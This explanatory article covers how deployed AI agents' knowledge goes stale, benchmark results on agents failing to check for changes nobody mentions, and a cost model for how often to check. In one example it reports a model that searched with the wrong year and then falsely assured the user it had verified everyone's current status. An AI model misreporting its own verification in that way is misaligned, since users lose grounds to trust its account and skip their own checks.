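# Proactive change detection in deployed AI agents: when to check the environment and when to update

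## How a deployed agent's knowledge goes out of date

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as search engines, databases and payment systems. A deployed agent does this in real use, often for weeks or months, while relying on facts it acquired earlier, such as prices, rules, delivery times and who is in charge of what. Some of these facts go stale, meaning they were true when the agent acquired them but no longer are. Proactive change detection means looking for such changes before the errors they cause become visible.

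A fictional shop, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, has an agent that answers customers and grants refunds under the company's refund policy. The managers change that policy once every 30 days on average (its change rate) and keep the current version on a policy page. That page is the authoritative source, the record that settles what the rule is. A check, meaning a deliberate look at the page to see whether the rule still holds, costs $0.50. Acting on an old policy costs $20 a day, about what the shop would lose by paying one $20 refund a day that it no longer owes. A single check costs only as much as 36 minutes on an old policy, but an agent that checked every 36 minutes would spend $20 a day on checks, as much as a permanently outdated agent loses.

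### Where the knowledge sits

The refund rule can reach the agent from four places, and it ages differently in each.

One source of a deployed agent's knowledge is the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. They contain little or no information about the world after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data end. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for the company's flagship model, which began to reach customers in early September. A policy that changes every 30 days would have changed about four times between those dates.

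A single date also makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Anthropic's *models overview* lists two dates for each model, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For two of the three models in an edition from the time of Claude Opus 4.7, the reliable knowledge cutoff is five months before the training data cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured the boundary by asking each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events, about seven for every week since 2021. It scored the answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score drops. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, although Anthropic declares a cutoff of January 2025. The average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped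 in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that the paper attributes to OpenAI. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find out how old its knowledge is. *Dated Data* (2024) had already reported mismatches between declared and measured cutoffs, and traced them to problems removing duplicate texts and to web crawls whose contents do not match the date of the crawl.

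A model also gives no warning when its weights are out of date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the model answered from older, less protective US thresholds and gave no hint that its information might be old. The EU had set its limit at 15 micrograms in February 2024.

The second place where knowledge goes out of date is the agent's memory, meaning the notes and records it keeps outside its weights and reads in later sessions. Suppose the refund agent noted in March that customers have 60 days to return a purchase, and in April the managers cut this to 14. The note stays the same, and searching the memory does not filter it out because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the question. Any notes based on it, such as one recording that a particular customer can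 return her lamp until May 20, also go stale. Deleting the old note would still be a mistake, because a stale memory may remain valid as a historical record, as *PACMI* observes. A customer who bought in March, for example, may well be owed the March terms.

The usual remedy for outdated weights is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of texts and gives the model what it finds. These collections also go out of date, and *HoH* (2025) describes outdated information as pervasive in them. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how an outdated document affects a model that already knows the right answer. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had reversed itself, kept the questions that a model answered correctly unaided, and then supplied evidence from the superseded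 source. The old document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama and 37% of those from Qwen, two families of open-weight models. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was no safer in their stress test, where it abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the dated document and the question fixed and moved only the supposed date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. The answers changed only modestly. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched its answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. For the refund agent, then, a copy of the policy marked "valid until April 3" is much more useful than one marked "written January 10", but someone has to notice the change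 before anyone can add the expiry date.

Finally, an agent's knowledge can go out of date during a task. If the agent reads a policy page at 9 a.m. and the customer comes back at 5 p.m., the morning's text is still in the conversation. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) argues that agents by default treat such a context as if no time had passed. How much this matters depends on how quickly the information changes. The paper sorts its 76 test scenarios into slow ones such as regulations, medium ones such as bookings and forecasts, and fast ones such as stock prices, which can change within seconds. It counts two opposite errors, reusing a value that has probably changed and fetching again one that has not, such as the Earth's radius. The agent's knowledge of its own actions can also go out of date. For example, a refund that went through at 9 a.m.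 may have been rejected by the bank by 5 p.m.

The same rule can appear in all four places, with a different age in each, so correcting it in one place does not change the others.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Machine learning's older terms for a changing world describe whole populations of cases. A model learns from examples of inputs *x* with right answers *y*. For the refund agent, *x* is a customer's message together with the order, and *y* is "refund" or "refuse". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model later receives, and divides it into three kinds.

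In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the right answer to any given input, *p(y|x)*, does not. For example, the shop might start selling furniture and get many messages about scratched tables. The right answer to each message is the same as it would have been last year, but the agent may never have learned to handle scratched tables.

In label shift, the frequency of the answers, *p(y)*, changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. Suppose 10% of claims deserve refusal, and the words "never arrived" occur in 20% of those and in 5% of the honest ones. A claim with these words then deserves refusal with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.045), or 31%. If the share of claims that deserve refusal rises to 25%, that probability becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0375), or 57%. The more likely answer for a claim with these words has changed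 from approval to refusal, even though dishonest claims are worded as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that a label shift can change *p(y|x)*, so kinds of shift that are defined separately can overlap in their effects.

Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and answer. Suppose a customer writes that she bought a lamp five weeks ago. She gets a refund under the 60-day policy but not under the 14-day policy. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a similar example from banking, where a sudden change in loan policy is a common cause. Concept shift can be hard to detect because the inputs may show no sign of it. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* describes one form in which the distribution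 of the data, ignoring the labels, is the same before and after the drift, so an agent that monitored only its incoming mail would miss the change.

### One fact or a whole distribution

An agent needs many observations to detect a shift in a distribution. Suppose the share of claims that should be refused may have risen from 10% to 25%, and three of the next ten claims should be refused. Three or more would turn up 7% of the time if the share were still 10%, and 47% of the time if it had risen to 25%, so ten claims are too few to tell. Among a hundred claims, the old share would give about 10 bad ones, give or take 3, and the new share about 25, so the two would be hard to confuse.

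Free text needs larger samples still. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared what people typed into deployed OpenAI models at different times, in different places and in different groups of users, with 1,000 prompts on each side of every comparison. The shifts were real and they mattered: small models that had learned from one set of prompts lost, on average, 73% of head-to-head comparisons on another set against models that had learned from matching data. (These were models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger ones.)

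The agent doesn't need a sample to find out whether the refund limit is still 60 days. It can read the policy page once, for $0.50, and if the managers keep the page current, reading it again at that time would add nothing. The result holds only for the time of the check.

When the managers shorten the time limit for refunds, a statistician who sees only claims and outcomes faces concept drift, and has to wait for enough wrong refunds to stand out from the usual errors. At one wrong refund a day, that could take weeks. An agent that knows its decisions depend on the time limit can look it up instead. This works only for facts that somebody has written down in a known place, so the agent couldn't look up whether customers have become less honest.

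### Suspecting, checking, updating and acting

An agent makes four decisions between a change in the refund policy and a correctly refused refund, and discussions of adaptive agents often fail to distinguish them. Suspecting means raising the estimated chance that a fact has changed, for instance because three customers in one morning mention a 14-day limit. Checking means opening the policy page. Updating means replacing the rule wherever the agent keeps it and noting the date the new one takes effect. Acting means refusing a refund, paying one, or reopening last week's cases.

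Checking and updating call for different amounts of evidence because mistakes in them do different amounts of harm. A check prompted by a groundless suspicion wastes $0.50. A wrong update misdirects every later case until someone corrects it, and the shop may not recover money it has already paid out. The three customers are a proxy, an indirect sign that does not settle the fact, and they may have been reading a competitor's website. A trigger, the rule that turns a signal into a next step, can safely respond to a proxy with a check. If it responded with an update, any three customers could change the policy the agent follows.

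The chain can also break later, when the agent opens the page and applies the new limit to the current customer but doesn't update its memory. The next session then starts from 60 days again. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of agent memory, separates three abilities: detecting that an earlier belief is outdated, rejecting a question that assumes the outdated state, and applying the new state unprompted in later behaviour. An agent with the first ability but not the third could correctly answer that the limit is now 14 days, and an hour later invite a customer to return a lamp bought more than a month earlier.

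### Reactive and proactive adaptation

Reactive adaptation begins after a change has caused damage. In May, the shop's accountants find that since April the agent has been paying refunds the company did not owe, and someone corrects the rule. The detection delay, the time between the change and its discovery, lasts as long as the accounts take, and 30 days of delay cost $600. Proactive adaptation checks for a possible change on a schedule or after a hint, when few or no refunds have gone wrong. Reactive adaptation is still useful because it can catch changes in facts that nobody thought to list. But it works only if somebody notices the errors, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

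Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) propose proactive change detection as a research goal in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* They want agents to look after their own data, and place change detection under continual adaptation, alongside updating knowledge incrementally and retaining old knowledge while adding new. Their examples are an agent working before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, as treatment guidelines and policies changed, and a web-browsing agent subject to changing privacy rules. They judge current agents to be largely reactive, updating only after performance has clearly dropped. They suggest that agents could constantly check the data for changes or monitor proxies such as news, and should weigh the benefits of a proactive update against its drawbacks. They also hold that adaptation must be autonomous to scale.

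Seedat and colleagues wrote a position paper with no method or experiment, and they state that they mean to spark discussion rather than to provide "explicit solutions". Their phrase about assessing the data covers both monitoring thousands of messages statistically and checking a policy page once, which differ enormously in speed and in the resources they need.

They do answer one objection that applies to the refund agent, which is that better reasoning will make special data skills unnecessary. They reply that reasoning cannot compensate for missing or unreliable data. This is true, since the agent cannot work out the number 14 by thinking about the 60-day policy. But the reply is weaker against someone who expects a better reasoner to open the page because its copy of the policy is five weeks old. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

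The paper also doesn't give a formula for weighing an update's value against its cost. Such a calculation needs at least the shop's three figures, and a real agent would have to estimate them, starting with how often its facts change.

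## Do agents check for changes that nobody mentions?

A customer who asks the refund agent "Is the limit still 60 days?" has told it what to look up. Customers more often ask something like "Can I send back the lamp I bought five weeks ago?" The answer still depends on the current limit, but nothing in the question suggests that the limit may have changed. The agent has no reason to open the policy page unless it notices that it is relying on a remembered number that may be out of date. An agent can be poor at noticing this even if it is very good at finding the new limit when asked.

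### The same change, with and without a question about it

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested both abilities on the same events. In its opening example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had web search switched on. When asked whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy would be open, it found that the museum is closed until October 2027 and suggested alternatives. When asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it included the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

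They then built a large set of such pairs, based on events that change a fact, such as whether a museum is open. A direct probe asks outright about that fact. An indirect probe is any other question whose acceptable answers the event has changed, such as the request for an itinerary. If a model passes the direct probe but fails the indirect one, difficulty finding the news is unlikely to be the reason.

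The benchmark covers deaths and departures from office, which the researchers drew from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. All the events happened between February and June 2026, after the latest knowledge cutoff that any provider reports for the tested models. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on March 5. The direct probe is a question about whether he is alive. The indirect probe is a request for veteran British computer scientists, outspoken about early flaws in programming languages, who could write a new foreword for an anthology. Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on March 28, and the indirect probe for her departure is a request for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities.

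A model might leave Hoare out by chance, without learning of his death. To rule this out, the researchers gave the model each request three times with search switched off, and kept the request only if the model recommended the outdated person every time. Each model therefore scores zero on its own set of indirect probes without search. With search on, an answer fails if it still recommends the person, but not if it only mentions them in a historical role. Another language model graded the answers, and one author who labelled a sample by hand agreed with it on at least 98.5% of the answers of each type. Most of the answers that passed still named the person, usually with a note about the death or departure, so few of the passes look accidental.

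The filter also restricts the error rates to requests where a model's memory reliably leads it wrong. The filter kept 935 of the 10,390 requests about deaths (9%) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 3,092 (30%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The error rates therefore don't measure the share of all recommendations that are out of date.

Six of the eight models in the study come with a search tool from their own provider. The table shows their accuracy with that tool and high reasoning effort, on up to 200 events of each kind.

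| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, not mentioned | Offices, asked directly | Offices, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |

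The median gap between direct and indirect accuracy was 27.5 points on deaths and 15.0 on offices. At low effort, it was 40.5 and 18.7 points. For every model except Gemini, low effort meant the researchers had turned reasoning off. The larger gaps therefore describe models that answer without reasoning first, which is a cheap and common way to run them but not the best they can do.

The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, were tested only in a second setup, where all eight models used the same search tool and the researchers could read every query. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst in this setup. With reasoning off, it answered 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly but only 26.5% of the indirect ones, and it ran no search on 68% of the indirect ones. When it searched at least twice on an indirect question, it was right 79% of the time, close to the median of 82% for the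 other models and settings. On questions about offices, it came within three points of the best model. It could search well enough, but it seldom checked whether somebody was still alive.

### How the agents missed the news

Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures under the common search tool into four types, according to how close the agent came to the news.

Agents most often failed to run a query that could have revealed the change when the change was a death. They either ran no search or searched for something else. For example, a user preparing a gallery show wanted to commission a new piece and asked for veteran British artists known for drawing landscapes on an iPad. Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes, read about them, and recommended Hockney, who had died on June 11. When asked directly, the same model could find out that he was dead.

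Sometimes an agent runs a search related to the change but doesn't check for the change itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched to see whether the film director Alexander Kluge was "still active 2025", found that his production company was in business, and recommended him for a festival. Kluge had died in March 2026. In the same session, the model did search to see whether another director, Edgar Reitz, was still alive.

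In a third type of failure, the agent explicitly searches for a change but searches ineffectively. While looking for guest curators for a vintage car show, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" and found reports of his 103rd and 104th birthday celebrations, but he had died in February 2026. The model's instructions included the current date, yet it put the wrong year in the query. It then assured the user that it had verified everyone's current status, which gave the user less reason to check.

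The last type is a reasoning error, in which the agent has the relevant information but ignores it. GLM-5.1's search returned a *Sports Illustrated* report that the quarterback Craig Morton had died at 83, but the model still recommended him to lead a selection process.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, the model ran no relevant search in at least 75% of the failures on deaths. Failures on officeholders were spread more evenly across the four types. The researchers suggest that models are more inclined to check officeholders because they change so routinely, whereas the phrase "veteran British artist" doesn't prompt a search for an obituary.

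More reasoning helped almost entirely because it led models to search. On requests about deaths, moving from low to high effort reduced failures without a relevant search by 28.9 percentage points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. On requests about offices, those failures fell by 9.1 points and accuracy rose by 9.4. No other type of failure changed by more than 5 points for any model. GPT-5.4 shows the effect most clearly. On a set of 200 requests about deaths given to five models, it searched on 41.5% and got 26.0% right with reasoning off. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% and got 90.5% right, with a median of 16 queries per request. Kimi K2.6's accuracy on the same requests barely improved, from 78.5% to 79.0%, because it already searched on most of them without reasoning.

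Telling models to search did not close the gap. With the common search tool, every model received the current date, its knowledge cutoff (or an assumed one, where the provider reports none) and an instruction to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. The median gap on deaths was still 42.5 points at low effort and 21.8 at high effort. The instruction only helps if the model first considers whether the fact might have changed, which is the ability being tested. Phukan and colleagues expect that an instruction to verify every fact behind an answer before giving it would do better, but they did not test this.

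Two other studies suggest what prompts models to search. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten models on questions about government services and rules, and found that they search much more often on local questions than on national ones. It attributes this to models knowing less about local matters. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), search agents tended to guess from memory and search mainly to confirm the guess. If a model searches when it knows little about a topic, and then looks for support for its guess, it will go wrong on famous people, because it knows a great deal about them. Qwen's search for Hockney's landscapes fits this pattern, though neither study tested the explanation on deaths.

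### Why checking one's own assumptions is not enough

Verifying every assumption behind an answer can take many checks. An agent planning a 15-stop itinerary might assume that each stop is open, has tickets left and can be reached in time. That makes 45 checks, and each stop that fails needs a replacement, which requires three more. The agent also has to identify its assumptions before it can check them, because the answer doesn't list them. For example, a recommendation to invite a speaker depends on the speaker being alive but doesn't state this. Phukan and colleagues therefore want agents to check selectively, based on how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much of the answer depends on it.

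Their safari example raises a harder problem. A user asks where to go on safari next month, and a drought around a popular reserve has driven the animals elsewhere. The agent remembers the reserve, confirms that it is open, and recommends it. Every assumption the agent thought of was true, but the advice is poor because sightings would be better at reserves it never considered.

The agent arguably should also have checked its false assumption that the animals were where they usually are, but an agent that starts from the request has to think of a drought before it can look for one. Many other things could spoil a safari, such as a disease outbreak, a washed-out road or a strike by the guides. If the agent already knew of the drought, it could easily infer that sightings would suffer. The refund agent could have the same problem during a postal strike. It could check the 14-day limit, find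 it unchanged, and tell a customer that she has plenty of time to send back her lamp when she has no way of posting it.

For such cases the agent needs some recent knowledge before the request arrives. The authors propose continual learning, which means updating the model's weights as the world changes. The model wouldn't have to remember an event exactly. If it had learned that an election was coming, that might be enough to prompt a search for who now holds the office. The authors have not tested this proposal, and they acknowledge that no training schedule can cover the days between the last update and the request.

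### When the page changes after the agent has read it

The agents in *BlindToChange* started with outdated knowledge in their weights. An agent's information can also become outdated when a page changes a few minutes after the agent reads it, as with the refund agent's morning copy of the policy.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on an unannounced change in a simulated workplace. In one task, the agent had to combine information from mail, a calendar and a booking portal to book a suitable clinic appointment in at most 48 actions. The portal first displayed the location of a session. When the agent next made a request in the booking form, the software changed the location in the database without announcing it. The session record stayed available throughout, so the agent could have found the new location by reopening that page.

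Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions. When the confirmation step displayed nothing extra, the model succeeded on 0 of 16. When the step displayed a reminder to verify the session, with a link to the record, the model succeeded on 2 of 16 and followed the link only once. When the step also displayed the current location, the model succeeded on 15 of 16.

The difference between the reminder and the displayed location is too large to attribute to chance. Opus 5 succeeded on 13 bookings with the location displayed that it failed with the reminder, and the reverse never happened. If the two worked equally well, all 13 cases would fall on one side about once in 4,096 experiments (*p* = 0.0002). The result remains significant after correction for all twelve tests in the paper (*p* = 0.003). The reminder's own effect, two successes against none, is too small to distinguish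 from chance, but the authors warn that this does not show that reminders have no effect. They also note that displaying the location saved the agent several steps under a fixed limit, so the results do not show whether the agent failed to think of checking or did not spend the steps on it.

In the second task the agent approved insurance claims. The right amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit),

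and the software lowered or raised the limit after the agent had read the policy. Take a claim of $900 with a deductible of $100. Under an old limit of $1,000 the right payment is $800, and if the limit has since dropped to $600 it is $600. Each model handled ten claims with nothing extra displayed, and the same ten with the current policy displayed again before approval.

Here Opus 5 succeeded in 10 of 10 runs both with and without the policy displayed again. Without the display, it went back to the policy record after the change in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in one run of ten and succeeded once, applying the old limit in the other nine. With the display, it succeeded in 9 of 10. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded in 0 of 10 runs without the display and 5 of 10 with it.

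Without help, Opus 5 thus always succeeded in the insurance task but never in the clinic task. One difference is that the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. This phrase doesn't reveal that anything has changed, but it specifies which version applies, and that may have been enough to make Opus 5 check the record again. It wasn't enough for Sonnet 5 or Gemini, which had the same phrase. Kadu and colleagues did not vary the wording within a task, so they cannot tell how much of the difference in Opus 5's results it explains.

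Only the clinic result for a single model is firm. Sonnet 5's improvement is significant in the preregistered test (*p* = 0.008) but not after correction for twelve tests (*p* = 0.078), and the authors chose those twelve only after seeing the insurance results. Gemini's improvement is not significant at the 0.05 level even without the correction (*p* = 0.06). Each model made one attempt per case and condition. A clinic experiment with Sonnet 5 was unfinished at its deadline, with 21 of 51 runs counted, and the authors draw no conclusions from it.

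### Checking while the world keeps moving

In a long task, facts have more time to change and the agent has more chances to check them again. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates six real cities where traffic, weather, opening hours and local events change on a virtual clock. The agent decides what to look up and when to let the clock advance. A typical request is to find a restaurant for a group whose members set out from different places.

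The researchers prepared 149 tasks, each in two versions with the same request and starting conditions. In the static version, nothing relevant changes. In the changing version, events invalidate the original solution. For example, the restaurant that suited everybody becomes unavailable, while another extends its hours. The researchers ran nine models three times on each task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and an experimental DeepSeek-V4 model.

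Average success was 19.1% in the static version. It fell to 5.7% when only events relevant to the task occurred (a relative fall of 70.3%), and to 4.0% when unrelated events occurred as well (79.3%). These relative falls are large, but the baseline was low, since the models failed about four tasks in five even in the static version. The size of the fall also varied by model. With only relevant events, Sonnet 5 fell from 22.8% to 2.7%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 26.2% to 14.1%.

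A changing task could be harder because the agent has to plan twice. To separate this from the difficulty of noticing changes, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash a version of the task with all the necessary updates supplied. The three models' average success rate was 21.9% with no changes, 16.3% when they received the updates, and 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves. Having to discover the changes therefore accounted for 9.1 of the 14.7 percentage points lost, and having to deal with them accounted for the other 5.6.

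The agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time, and adding unrelated events did not make them query later. Making more queries did not help much by itself. However many they made, the agents saw on average fewer than 30% of the events they needed to know about. Models that made more of their queries late in the task tended to succeed more often, but this is a loose association across only nine models.

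Agents that had already looked up the affected information rechecked it after it changed in about two-thirds of runs. They never did so in 31.1% of runs when only relevant events occurred, and in 33.6% when unrelated events occurred too. Among all runs that reached a relevant event, however, only 20.6% and 18.0% included a query aimed at what had changed. If a recheck counts as such a query, most agents must never have looked up the affected information in the first place, so they had nothing to recheck. They had missed a condition that their plan depended on, like the traveller's agent that never asks about the drought.

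Agents also often made wrong decisions after finding the changes. In the runs where the agent saw every necessary event, it decided correctly 43.1% of the time with only relevant events and 39.9% when there were unrelated ones as well. In more than a third of these runs, it reported the changes correctly but still decided wrongly. A language model assigned one main cause to each failure, and for 79.4% of failures that cause was not monitoring changes. This share probably overstates the importance of monitoring, because an agent that misses a change has no chance to mishandle it.

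### Newer models

*BlindToChange* tested models from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of them. The other two experiments tested some of these successors, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and these still missed changes they could have found with their tools. None of the three experiments tested GPT-6 Astra.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) places agents in environments whose rules change partway through and compares the agents' descriptions of the environment before and after the change. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall, and in 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna, the most recent model with a relevant result. The agents had to infer hidden rules by experiment, which is harder than reading a page, so these figures don't carry over to the refund agent. They do make it unwise to assume that a newer model will check for changes without prompting.

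*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) follows agents through a series of related tasks and describes one case in which GPT-5.5 recovered from an unannounced change. The agent was delivering files to a directory it had recorded in its notes, and the directory changed before the seventh task. The agent rechecked at the ninth task, corrected that entry in its notes, left five valid entries alone, and used the correction in five later deliveries. This is encouraging compared with the failures in the other tests, but it is a single case, and the agent took two tasks to notice the change.

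Telling an agent that nobody will be watching may not solve the problem. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) had agents write programs for later unattended use, along with checks to raise an alarm when something went wrong. In one setting, a paragraph explained that the program would run every day on its own. The checks by Qwen3.8-27B missed 94% of the failures without this paragraph and 84% with it. Two other models did worse with the paragraph, with misses rising from 51% to 87% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and from 86% to 100% for gemma-4-31B. These models are smaller than most of those above.

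GPT-5.4's result in *BlindToChange* is still the best evidence that the gap can close. With its own search tool and high effort, it scored only 8 points lower on deaths and 5 points lower on offices when the question did not mention the change.

### Were the agents wrong not to look?

In all three experiments, agents did much better when they didn't have to notice the change themselves because someone asked about it, displayed the new value or supplied the updates. The settings differ enough that this agreement strengthens the finding somewhat. *BlindToChange* uses real events and the live web, but it covers only two kinds of event, both about well-known people. *EnvOS* and *LiveGeo* cover bookings, claims and travel plans, but both are simulations, and *EnvOS* has only 10 or 16 cases per comparison.

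None of these studies shows how often agents give outdated answers in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases in which something relevant had changed. In the clinic test, the location moved between reading and booking in all 16 cases. If a real clinic moved a given session once every 100 days and the agent took ten minutes to book, the chance of the location changing in between would be about 1 in 14,400. A receptionist who had just read the location would not normally check it again, and it may be sensible for an agent to do the same in a clinic where sessions rarely move. Kadu and colleagues say that their results do not extend to changes at naturally occurring times.

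This excuse is much weaker for older knowledge. If a model's training data end in January and it answers a question in September, people could have died or lost elections in the eight months between. The refund agent's copy of the policy is five weeks old, and the policy changes every 30 days, so the copy is probably already wrong.

The main scores also don't penalise unnecessary checks. An agent that looked up everything before every answer would lose no points in *BlindToChange*, and in the two simulations it would lose points only if it ran out of steps. Cheng and colleagues' test does penalise unnecessary fetches. GPT-5.4's 16 queries per recommendation may be justified if they prevent it from sending a conference invitation to someone who has died, but if the refund agent made 16 queries at $0.50 each, it would spend $8 on every question about a $20 refund.

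## How often to check: the cost of looking against the cost of being out of date

A check is worth paying for when it is likely enough to prevent a big enough mistake. For a single decision, the agent should check a fact if

p × L > c,

where *p* is the probability that the fact has changed since the last check, *L* is the loss from acting on the old version if it has, and *c* is the cost of the check. Without the check, the agent loses *pL* on average. With it, the agent pays *c* and avoids the loss, provided the check gives the right answer.

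### One check before one decision

To find *p*, the agent needs some assumption about how changes arrive. The usual one is a Poisson process, in which changes come at random at a constant average rate *r*, and a long quiet spell makes the next change neither more nor less likely. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes this as the most standard assumption in work on keeping copies of web pages up to date. If *a* days have passed since the last check, cut them into *n* short moments. Each moment passes without a change with probability 1 − ra/n, and all of them do with probability (1 − ra/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ra) as the moments get shorter. So

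p = 1 − e^(−ra).

The customer with the lamp asks about a purchase made five weeks ago, and the agent's copy of the policy is also five weeks old. If the policy changes once every 30 days on average, the probability *p* that the copy is out of date is 1 − e^(−35/30), or 69%. A wrong refund costs $20, so the expected loss is $13.77, far more than the $0.50 cost of a check. If the agent had read the page an hour earlier, *p* would be 0.14% and the expected loss about 3 cents. The expected loss equals the cost of a check when *p* reaches 2.5%, about 18 hours after the last check.

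A check can only help if its result could change what the agent does. A lamp bought ten days ago qualifies for a refund under both the 60-day and the 14-day limit, so the age of the agent's copy hardly matters for this customer unless the managers might set a limit below ten days. *L* should therefore be an average over the possible new versions, including those that don't change the decision.

Even a rare change can be worth checking for if the whole answer depends on it. Suppose a museum closes for a long renovation once in 50 years, and the agent's knowledge is eight months old. The chance that the museum has closed since then is 1.3%. If a traveller is going to Normandy mainly for this museum and would waste $1,000 if it were closed, the expected loss is about $13, or 26 times the cost of a check. If the museum is one of fifteen stops and a closure would waste $20 worth of the traveller's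 time, the expected loss is 26 cents and the check isn't worth it. Phukan and colleagues call for systems that identify which of their own assumptions may be out of date, and comparing *pL* with *c* shows which of those are worth checking.

The rule fails when one check serves many decisions. Suppose the shop gets 100 refund requests a day, and relying on an outdated policy causes one mistake a day that costs $20. The average loss per request is then 20 cents, less than the cost of a check. An agent that judged each request separately would never open the policy page, even if it knew the policy had changed, and the shop would lose $20 every day. When many decisions depend on the same fact, checking it on a schedule makes more sense.

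### The best interval between checks

Engineers have the same problem with machines whose failures only an inspection reveals. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimizes the sum of checking costs and expected losses from undetected failure.

For the refund policy, a check every *T* days costs *c/T* a day. The copy is out of date with probability 1 − e^(−rt) when *t* days have passed since the last check. Averaging this from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T* gives the share of time the agent spends on an old policy, and multiplying by *l*, the loss per day on an old policy, gives the total daily cost:

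C(T) = c/T + l[1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)].

When *T* is short compared with the average time between changes, the expression in square brackets is close to rT/2. This is because a change is about equally likely to come at any moment between two checks, so it waits half an interval on average before the agent finds it. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for undetected failures in machines. The daily cost is then roughly c/T + rlT/2. Its slope, −c/T² + rl/2, is zero at

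T = √(2c/(rl)).

For the refund agent, the best interval between checks is approximately √(2 × 0.50 × 30/20), or 1.22 days. The exact formula gives 1.24 days, about 30 hours, at a cost of $0.81 a day.

| Time between checks | Checks, per day | Expected loss from an old policy, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $12.00 | $0.01 | $12.01 |
| 12 hours | $1.00 | $0.17 | $1.17 |
| 1 day | $0.50 | $0.33 | $0.83 |
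| 30 hours (best) | $0.40 | $0.41 | $0.81 |
| 2 days | $0.25 | $0.65 | $0.90 |
| 7 days | $0.07 | $2.16 | $2.23 |
| 30 days | $0.02 | $7.36 | $7.37 |

The total changes little near its minimum. Checking twice as often as is best, or half as often, raises it by only about a quarter. The best interval depends on the square root of the change rate, so misjudging that rate by a factor of four also raises the total by only about a quarter.

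Checking at regular intervals keeps an agent more up to date than checking equally often at random times. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* compares the two patterns for visits to a web page. By its formulas, the refund agent would spend 2% of its time on an old policy with regular checks every 30 hours and 4% with random ones, and the total cost would rise from $0.81 to $1.20 a day. An agent that opens the page only when a customer prompts it is probably closer to the random pattern.

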